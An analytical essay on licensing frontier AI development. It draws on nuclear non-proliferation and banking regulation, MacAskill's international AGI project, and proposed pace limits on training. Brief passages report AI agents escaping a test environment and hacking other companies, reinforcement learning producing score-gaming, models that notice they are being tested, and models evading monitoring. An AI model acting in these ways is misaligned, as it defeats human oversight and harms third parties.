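This argument is hard to answer if the main danger is losing control of the AI, but it is weaker if the main danger is misuse, because then it matters a great deal who has the system. Two approved laboratories, one American and one Russian, hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus, and other governments argue about whether to destroy those stocks, not about getting their own. But few governments see much to gain from owning smallpox. Exclusion probably causes more resentment when the forbidden thing is as valuable as frontier AI.

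The draft treaty's ban is also more conditional than "zero exceptions" suggests. Its preamble allows for human-level AI once the international community is confident of controlling it, and one article covers revising the threshold. But the same limit would bind everyone at any given time, and the argument depends mainly on that.

Permission can also change how the public and the courts see a company. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies would announce that they had a licence and understood the harms, carry on as usual, and face no real liability when their systems went wrong. West was worried about accountability, but weaker liability could also intensify the race, because fear of liability is one of the things that slow developers down. Even if lawmakers kept licensed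 companies fully liable, a regulator that had approved a system would share the blame for its failure, and so would have a reason to defend the company that built it.

### How the limits move

Suppose a licence lets its holder train models up to some ceiling. Each year without an accident gives the holder an argument for raising it, and a regulator who approved last year's models will find it awkward to call slightly larger ones unacceptable. Lowering the ceiling is harder because it could make half-built data centres useless. Their owners know exactly how much they would lose, while the people a lower ceiling protects may never know it protected them. The ceiling is therefore more likely to rise than fall unless the treaty changes the default. For example, the treaty could lower the ceiling every year unless members vote to keep it.

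This prediction is based on incentives, and AI thresholds are too new to test it well. A threshold can also be raised for reasons other than conceding to license holders. If research showed that models of a certain size were harmless, raising the threshold would free inspectors to watch the dangerous ones.

The number of places can grow too. Each admission sets a precedent for the next applicant, and members may want to admit their friends. A state outside can also threaten to build its own system unless members let it in.

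### MacAskill's international project

William MacAskill describes a project designed to grow in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and eventually superintelligence. Its working name is "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites, which MacAskill uses as his model. He presents the plan as work in progress and supports it only tentatively.

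The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Other governments and very large companies could pay to join later.

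| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Only governments vote, in proportion to their equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share in the table carried a vote, the founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed. Even if China bought all the equity open to later members, it could not block a decision the founders agreed on.

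Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. They would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP, and inspectors would check that the model couldn't automate much of AI research. The project could change this threshold as algorithms improved or as people learned more about AI's capabilities. It would therefore set the limit for everyone else while building the most advanced AI itself. It would have a commercial reason to keep the threshold low for others, and no outside regulator would limit its own training runs.

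A country that stayed out of the project but trained nothing above the threshold without permission would be in good standing. It would receive part of the profits, limited access to the project's models and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that kept training above the threshold without permission would lose all AI-related trade. With these benefits, excluded states would get more for accepting their exclusion than is assumed in the basic argument about legitimacy.

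MacAskill suggests the project fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. The project would then be far enough ahead to slow down at crucial points. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI development, and would "gladly trade" an earlier arrival of AGI for more control over how developers build it, including the ability to stop and start.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training runs would otherwise triple in size every year. A project that trains a model 10 times larger is then about two years ahead of schedule. If outsiders keep to their old pace, the project can spend those two years testing its model, and the world reaches the next stage no sooner than it would have. But if an outside rival responds by making its own runs three times larger than planned, the project's lead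 shrinks to about a year, which leaves less time for testing, and the rival's AI is a year more advanced than it would have been.

MacAskill expects a monopoly on AGI to lead to less racing than regulated private companies would, and to leave more time for dealing with AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. But the plan is less likely than a United Nations project to include China, and MacAskill says leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. China's likely response is the plan's main weakness, because China is the outsider most able to speed up. The founders could slow China down by controlling the supply of advanced chips. But if the Chinese government saw the United States and its allies multiply the size of their training runs, under a treaty that gave Washington most of the votes, it would probably not think it safe to wait.

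Exclusion could also encourage competition among allies. MacAskill lists threats other democracies could make to persuade the United States to share control. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead, or start their own project, an "Airbus for AGI". If AGI takes longer to arrive, they could develop their own capabilities and threaten to cut corners and race faster. MacAskill thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan would require so little of the United States. But if the United States still refused, an ally would have to start building AGI to make its threat credible.

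### Two classes of nuclear state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the best-known international agreement that lets some states have a dangerous technology and forbids it to others. According to Gibbons (2021), members that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. The rest promised never to seek them and had to conclude safeguards agreements, which let inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, these states kept an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

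According to RANE's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 50* (2018), the treaty legitimised the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as nuclear-weapon states and left no legal way for other states to join them. It also obliged the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Apart from that obligation, their status is like an unusually secure licence, because no regulator can revoke it.

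Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so the legal list has stayed at five. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now also have nuclear weapons but are not on the list.

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices, and Pakistan tested its own later that month. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Jaswant Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the Indian tests with almost the same argument that critics now make against AI licences. If nuclear weapons made the five permanent members of the UN Security Council safer, Singh asked, why would they be dangerous in India's possession? The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it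 indefinitely, which Singh argued legitimised the five arsenals forever. Singh wrote that India could have kept its ability to build weapons in reserve if the world had not formally approved of other countries having them.

Singh was defending the government that had ordered the tests, and the dates only partly fit the argument. By Singh's own account, Indian leaders began looking into an underground explosion after a war with China in 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964, before the treaty existed. India's first test came in 1974, two decades before the extension. Singh also complained that China was helping Pakistan develop nuclear weapons while the United States did little about it. The treaty's inequality explains India's refusal to sign better than it explains why India wanted the bomb.

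It may still have made the bomb more attractive. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes India's 1998 tests to a new consensus among its leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition. The five recognised nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, so the bomb is easily seen as a mark of great-power status. A licence to build the most capable AI would probably be seen the same way if only great powers held one.

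India did join the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, which apply the same rules to everyone, and Singh presents this as consistent with its objection to the nuclear treaty. This is some evidence that states accept equal bans more readily than unequal ones. However, biological and chemical weapons would have done much less than nuclear weapons for India's security against China, so India may have found them easier to give up.

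### Banning the bomb for everyone

The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, makes no exception for the five and forbids the weapons to all its members. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are joining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them.

The members held their first review conference in New York in late November 2026. In allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres warns that nuclear risks are rising and urges the remaining countries to ratify. The members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

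So equal terms weren't enough to win over the states that mattered most. But the treaty is a poor test of what an early ban on superintelligence could do. Governments adopted it 72 years after the first nuclear explosions, and it would require nuclear powers to give up weapons around which they have built their armed forces and alliances. Developers would probably find it easier to give up superintelligence while they still only hope to have it, though this becomes harder as they invest more in building it.

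NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia have also stayed out of the prohibition treaty. Most have no nuclear weapons of their own, but the United States promises to protect them with its arsenal, so they benefit from the exception and have a reason to defend it. Sharing the benefits of a licensed AI project could have the same effect. A country that received profits and cheap access to the models would have reason to oppose shutting the project down, which would make the permission harder to withdraw.

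Permission does not always prevent a taboo from forming. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though five may lawfully keep them. Fear of retaliation explains some of this restraint, but many scholars think a taboo against using the weapons also developed. A similar taboo might develop against some uses of licensed AI, such as designing pathogens. But it would come too late if building the system were the most dangerous step.

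### Fewer states seeking the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record looks good, which is not what one would expect if unequal permission mainly attracted imitators. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, more than 190 countries have signed the treaty and only North Korea has withdrawn. No country has produced nuclear weapons while it was subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

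The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is hard to measure because governments choose whether to join. A state that never wanted the bomb gives up nothing by signing, so members might have behaved the same way without the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies that try to account for this. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

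In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that had a similar likelihood. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Governments that want the bomb have good reason to conceal it, so a hidden difference between the two groups could still explain part of the gap, but it would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

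This is evidence against the idea that a two-class system necessarily draws more states into the forbidden activity. It doesn't help much in choosing between a two-class system and an equal ban, because Fuhrmann and Lupu could only compare states inside the existing treaty with states outside it. Nobody can observe what other states would have done if the United States and the Soviet Union had both renounced the bomb in 1968. There is also some statistical evidence that the wider non-proliferation regime discouraged states from starting nuclear programmes but made states that already had them less likely to abandon them.

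### Whether supervised reactors lead to weapons

The treaty permits civilian nuclear energy under inspection, much as an AI scheme might permit supervised work below its top tier. This lower tier grew partly because of rivalry between the superpowers. In the 1950s both gave up secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology with allied states such as France and China, which both later built the bomb. Soon after the sharing began, the superpowers worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites (Colgan and Miller 2019, *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*). Two rival AI blocs could easily share access to their models and chips in the same way to win allies, and agree on inspections only later.

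Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear help leads to weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood.

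Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied power reactors rather than agreements, and counted 28 countries that had operated them or begun building them by 2009 without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. Only five countries had an energy programme before a weapons programme, and one of them, Iran, had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began. The table gives the chance that a country started a weapons programme in any one year between 1954 and 2000.

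| What counts as an energy programme | With one | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The answer reverses if reactors under construction are counted, because countries with energy programmes are then more likely to start weapons programmes. This difference is close to statistically significant, but it shrinks once Miller accounts for wealth and industry. Countries with energy programmes then have about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A country's industrial capacity matters far more, multiplying the odds by about seven.

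All these percentages come from about 15 new weapons programmes over the whole period. Miller admits that such rare events make an effect hard to detect, so the results rule out a strong link between reactors and weapons more convincingly than a weak one. Having reactors also didn't clearly help countries that pursued the bomb to get it. Four of the nine with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

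Miller argues that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but also create two political obstacles. A civilian programme buys equipment abroad, employs scientists whom foreign spies can watch and usually has to admit inspectors, so a secret weapons effort is more likely to be detected. Sanctions also hurt more, because most countries with reactors depend on imported fuel that suppliers can cut off. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Governments that wanted secrecy often did without power reactors. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired uranium enrichment technology largely unnoticed. American intelligence underestimated its progress, partly because analysts expected Iraq to rely on a reactor.

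Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two researchers counted different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They may have gained training and contacts without the large, visible industry that attracts inspectors and depends on foreign fuel. Sharing nuclear knowledge may therefore help more countries become able to build weapons, while a supervised industry gives outsiders ways to notice and punish any attempt to build them.

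For AI, this suggests that supervision below the top tier is safer when the supervised developers keep needing something from the supervisors. A country that rents computing power from a licensed data centre can lose access overnight, whereas one that has bought its own chips can use them for years, and its engineers will still know how to train large models even if the treaty collapses. Nuclear suppliers had lasting influence over their customers because those customers needed foreign fuel, but a scheme that simply sold chips to its members would soon lose most of its influence over them.

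### How a closed list can hold

Many governments think the nuclear list is unfair, yet most have lived with it for decades. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this with a game-theoretic model in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Forcing every state to give up the bomb would have been too great a burden for the superpowers. Coercion was practical only against a few holdouts, so most states had to comply willingly, in exchange for benefits. The superpowers also had to act together, both to share the burden and to stop either from taking advantage of the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the arrangement substantially reduced proliferation.

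States that gave up the bomb received reactors in return. They also expected the great powers to stop other states from getting the bomb, a point the historian Hal Brands stresses in a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). Two neighbouring rivals may both prefer that neither has nuclear weapons, but neither wants to be the only one without them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's safest individual choice leaves both worse off. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats proliferation as many such local dilemmas, which the superpowers can address with a mix of threats and bribes.

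This helps explain why India objected so strongly. A state can put up with a distant superpower's arsenal if it trusts that the rival next door will have none. India bordered both Pakistan and China, a recognised nuclear power. By Singh's account, China was helping Pakistan, so India would have had to accept the inequality without the protection that made it bearable for others.

Collusion between the superpowers wasn't always reliable either. Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War, including Soviet worries about West Germany. He also thinks strategic priorities overrode non-proliferation when the two clashed. Brands quotes an American defence secretary, Harold Brown, who said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside "for the time being". Enforcers of an AI treaty would be tempted to do the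 same whenever an important ally broke the rules.

The closed list also did little to restrain its members. By the usual estimates, the world had somewhat fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and well over 60,000 by the mid-1980s. The American stockpile was already near its peak in 1968, so almost all of the increase came from the Soviet Union catching up with and then overtaking the United States. The total has since fallen to about 12,000. The five members had the same legal permission throughout, so permission alone can't explain both the rise and the fall. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the end of the Cold War and their agreements, explain much more.

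If the states permitted to have nuclear weapons expand their arsenals, their bargain with the states that are not permitted to have them may eventually weaken. The last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. A brief from the Quincy Institute warns that an arms race among the United States, Russia and China would give many states that have gone without nuclear weapons a reason to build them.

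Supporters of licensing can cite the nuclear record as good evidence that a closed list with shared benefits can keep the number of entrants low for a long time, even if many governments consider the arrangement unjust and the list's members go on building. But the nuclear arrangement relied on cooperation between the main rivals, both of which were on the list. MacAskill's plan would start with the United States as a founder and China outside. A closer copy of the nuclear bargain would make China a founder with comparable rights, which MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse.

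Excluded states might also find it harder to accept exclusion from AI than from nuclear weapons. A neighbour's promise not to build superintelligence is little comfort if the licensed project itself may soon dominate every industry and army. The gap between nuclear-armed states and others has stayed fairly stable because extra warheads add little to a large arsenal, but each generation of AI models could widen the gap between the licensed project and everyone else. States that accepted their exclusion at first might then change their minds.

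Keeping the list short would also do little to reduce the danger of losing control. If two holders each trained a model 10 times larger every few years, the risk would keep growing even though no new country had entered the race.

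## How supervision can slow licensed developers

Licensing slows licensed developers only if the licence conditions limit what they do and they have enough to lose by breaking those conditions. Two licence holders who may train whatever they like will keep racing each other, even if nobody else joins them.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 people at the likely licence holders, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that automated AI research could bring. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a slowdown, a licence or a ban.

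Competition can push two companies to skip safety tests that would benefit both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that three extra months of testing would gain each company 10 by reducing accidents. If only one company tests, the other releases first and takes 30 in sales from it. Each company is then 20 better off skipping the tests, whatever its rival does: it gets 30 instead of 10 if the rival tests, and 0 instead of −20 if the rival doesn't. So both skip the tests and get nothing, when each could have gained 10. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same idea to the real companies.

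Companies can slow down a little on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Six weeks may be too short for a rival to take many customers, so the claim that no company can slow down alone is more convincing for a delay of a year than for one of a month.

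### How licence conditions change the incentive

If a regulator makes both companies test for three months, neither can take the other's customers by skipping the tests, and each keeps its 10.

Amodei wants the law to limit how quickly AI can help build better AI. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would be enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers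 could keep working with the previous model.

A regulator could also limit the compute used for research. Larsen and Dean propose letting a company use at most 15% of its compute to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI improving AI. They think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that time to set up something more durable.

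Other conditions make the next step depend on evidence instead of a date. A company with the fastest training team then has to wait for its safety researchers, so its managers have good reason to give them more staff and computers. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The evidence has to be hard to fake, because if a well-written document is enough, companies will work on the document instead of the safety research. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a promise to write a viable safety case would be easier to game than a numerical limit.

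Amodei hopes that competition can improve safety even without such conditions, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. A licence condition avoids part of this problem because it can apply to every company without a careful one having to lead.

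Companies lose less by coming second when they share the benefits. If a profit-sharing rule in the example returned 25 of the 30 in lost sales to the slower company, a company that skipped the tests would gain only 5 and lose 10. Both companies would therefore test even without an inspector. But competitors are unlikely to return five-sixths of what they win from each other unless a government makes them.

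### What a licence holder has to lose

Without such generous sharing, a company still gains 20 by secretly skipping the tests while its rival obeys the rule, so the regulator has to make companies lose more than 20 by cheating.

Suppose a licence is worth v a year and inspectors detect a breach with probability p. The company keeps what it gained from the breach, but if inspectors catch it, it loses the licence permanently from next year. Let d be the weight the company puts on next year compared with this year, so that if d is 0.9, 10 next year counts as much as 9 now. The year after next has a weight of d², and so on. The lost income is then worth v(d + d² + d³ + …), or v·d/(1 − d), and a breach doesn't pay if

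gain from the breach < p·v·d/(1 − d).

The table gives the largest gain that a licence worth 10 a year (v = 10) can deter. With p = 0.5, this is 45 when d = 0.9 but only 5 when d = 0.5.

| Weight on next year (d) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 45 | 81 |
| 0.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |

A company that could gain 20 would obey at every detection rate in the top row, only at the highest rate in the middle row, and never in the bottom row. When a company cares little about next year, better inspection can't fully make up for that.

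The weight d depends on both a company's patience and its confidence that its licence will keep its value, because a licence is worth nothing if the scheme collapses. A company that discounts future income by 5% a year, and sees a 5% chance each year that its licence will become worthless, has a d of about 0.9. If it thinks the chance is 47%, perhaps because it expects a rival to build superintelligence, its d is about 0.5. Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. People who expect changes that fast may not care much about licence income in 2032. The threat of losing a licence is therefore weakest when people think the most dangerous AI is close.

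A bond helps with this, because the company loses it immediately. When d = 0.5 and p = 0.5, a bond of 80 raises the largest deterred gain from 5 to 45. The regulator could also delete a model that a company trained illegally, so that the company profits only if nobody catches it. With a 50% chance of detection, deletion doubles the largest gain that a licence can deter. But deletion comes too late if the company has already used the model to build a better one.

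All of these penalties fail if a breach could bring decisive power. When v = 10 and d = 0.9, even certain detection deters gains only up to 90, and a company or state that expected to dominate every rival would value that dominance at far more than 90. It might also escape the penalty by using its new system to defy the regulator. Supervisors would have to stop such a breach while it was in progress. Frequent inspections help because they make detection more likely and reduce the gain by limiting how far a cheat can get between visits.

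A regulator could strengthen deterrence by making licences more valuable, but this would worsen the rent-seeking problem. Doubling v from 10 to 20 doubles the largest gain that can be deterred, from 45 to 90. It also doubles the total value of a permanent licence, from 100 to 200 when d = 0.9. In Tullock's contest model, four rivals would together spend 150 to win the more valuable licence, up from 75.

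The two effects needn't be equally large, because a company that loses its licence loses all its top-tier income, whereas licensing adds only the premium to the prize for outsiders. If the technology alone would earn 8 a year and the premium is 2, a licensed company has 10 a year to lose, but licensing has added only 2 a year to the prize. Even if an open licence carried no premium, the threat of losing it could still discipline its holders, provided that top-tier AI was profitable for them. They would have little to lose if competition left them with hardly any profit.

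### The evidence from banking

Economists have studied this problem in banks, which need a charter to operate. American law long made charters valuable by restricting competition, for example by limiting where banks could open branches. Deposit insurance tempted banks to gamble, because they kept the profits from risky loans while the insurer covered much of the loss if they failed. Michael Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that valuable charters had discouraged this gambling until growing competition reduced their value.

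Keeley compared large American bank holding companies. Those with a high market value relative to the book value of their assets, which Keeley took as a sign of market power, had more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, apparently because those depositors thought them safer. This is evidence that a valuable licence encourages caution, but good managers may make a bank both more valuable and safer, so the licence's value probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

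*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz, 2000) models the same temptation in banks. A bank stays prudent if the extra profit from gambling is smaller than the value of the future profits it would lose if the gamble failed, multiplied by the chance of failure. The deterrence condition for an AI licence is almost the same, with the chance of detection replacing the chance of failure.

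Their model also shows how a safety rule can partly undermine itself. If regulators make banks hold more capital, the owners lose more of their own money when a gamble fails. But capital is expensive, so the rule also reduces the future profits that owners would lose if the bank failed. Hellmann and colleagues found that regulators could do better by also capping the interest banks pay depositors. Banks then spend less competing for deposits, so their charters are worth more.

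Safety rules for AI could have the same mixed effect. If expensive testing reduced the yearly value of a licence from 10 to 6, the largest gain the licence could deter would fall from 45 to 27 when p = 0.5 and d = 0.9. The tests might still be worth having, but the regulator would need better inspection or a larger bond to make up for the weaker deterrent.

A speed limit could work more like the ceiling on interest, because companies would spend less on trying to get ahead of one another. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. If customers want the extra capacity, the company could earn more while it slows down, at least until its models become outdated.

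Economists disagree about whether less competition makes banks safer. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) pointed out that a bank with market power can charge borrowers more, which may push them into riskier projects. The analogy with AI is also limited, because no bank could gain power over its regulator by gambling. Banking is therefore better evidence about ordinary cheating than about an attempt to build a decisive weapon.

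### Whether companies may agree to slow down

A ceiling on deposit rates raises banks' profits at savers' expense. AI companies that slow down together might likewise profit at their customers' expense, and some of those customers have sued.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for industry-wide cooperation on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, all within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a lawsuit on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The subscribers also cite the July statement as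 a sign that the coordination began earlier.

The subscribers may have trouble proving that the companies agreed to slow down, because public replies to an essay are not obviously a binding agreement. But the legal risk is still a problem for voluntary pacing. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could hold certain safety talks. Altman said companies needn't wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin the work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so they could collaborate.

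The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. A government licence could therefore avoid much of the dispute, because each company would obey a public rule instead of making a private deal with its rivals. This is an important advantage over voluntary pacing. Customers would still be worse off if the limit was unnecessarily strict, but they could challenge the regulator's decision.

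### What a pace limit should measure

Pachocki based the proposed common limits partly on pretraining loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in a single number and companies can measure it before reinforcement learning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he publishes OpenAI's figures even though they help competitors judge its progress, because he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

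Any such limit would have to come quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased model from November was at 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

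Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections to a limit based on loss. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (2026) describes the reply in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The figures for four OpenAI models illustrate Kaplan's objection that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. The capability score combines results from many tests.

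| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit. Customers don't pay for a good pretraining loss, so a company can make its loss look worse without hurting its product. A low score on a broad set of capability tests is harder to fake, because the company must either sell a worse model or lie. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that could never write the letter Z might still be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite. They expect auditors to notice anything that obvious but are less sure about subtler changes, such as training a model to predict several words at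 once.

The remaining objection is that the limit might make AI more dangerous. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four recent Claude models, in which the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so Kaplan treats the result as preliminary. He also concedes that stronger pretraining lets models do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

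A pace limit affects companies differently, so self-interest could influence which measure they prefer. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per piece, so a common limit that didn't adjust for the difference would stop Anthropic sooner. But a capability limit could also stop Anthropic first, so this disadvantage may not explain Kaplan's objections. Anthropic's best released model has a higher capability score than OpenAI's, 179.4 against 176.4, although the two companies' models didn't take the tests under identical conditions. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing the companies' losses.

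Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research has been automated. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of the development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. Several measures are harder to game than one, but a company that exceeds one limit can point to the limits it has stayed within and say its model is safe, so the regulator should decide in advance whether exceeding any one limit is enough to stop the work.

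Limits on training compute may be even less useful for slowing these companies. Kaplan thinks a developer with no restrictions on its internal research could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

Every pace limit also leaves companies with unused progress. If researchers keep finding better algorithms but can't use them in a stronger model, a company that breaks the limit could catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress. But the gain from cheating grows each year while the value of the licence may stay the same, so a limit that a regulator can easily enforce through deterrence at first may become much harder to enforce after three years.

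### Who could verify it

Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, which bank supervisors sometimes get at banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

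An early assessment shows how difficult it will be to reassure competitors. The evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to avoid accelerating other AI developers. That is a sensible reason, but a rival who reads the report has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them. METR also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

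A licensing authority could give inspectors from all the companies' home countries access to the full evidence and forbid them to share it. Each company would learn that its rivals were complying, but not what methods they used. Learning that a rival was ahead could still make a company hurry, so inspectors might do better to report only whether each company was within the limit.

Measuring compute is probably easier than judging research. Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures, for which a company would log every job on its chips and classify each one by whether it made models more capable. They admit that the basic version isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more reason to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability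 research might really be using 21%, which is still far below the 64% in their example.

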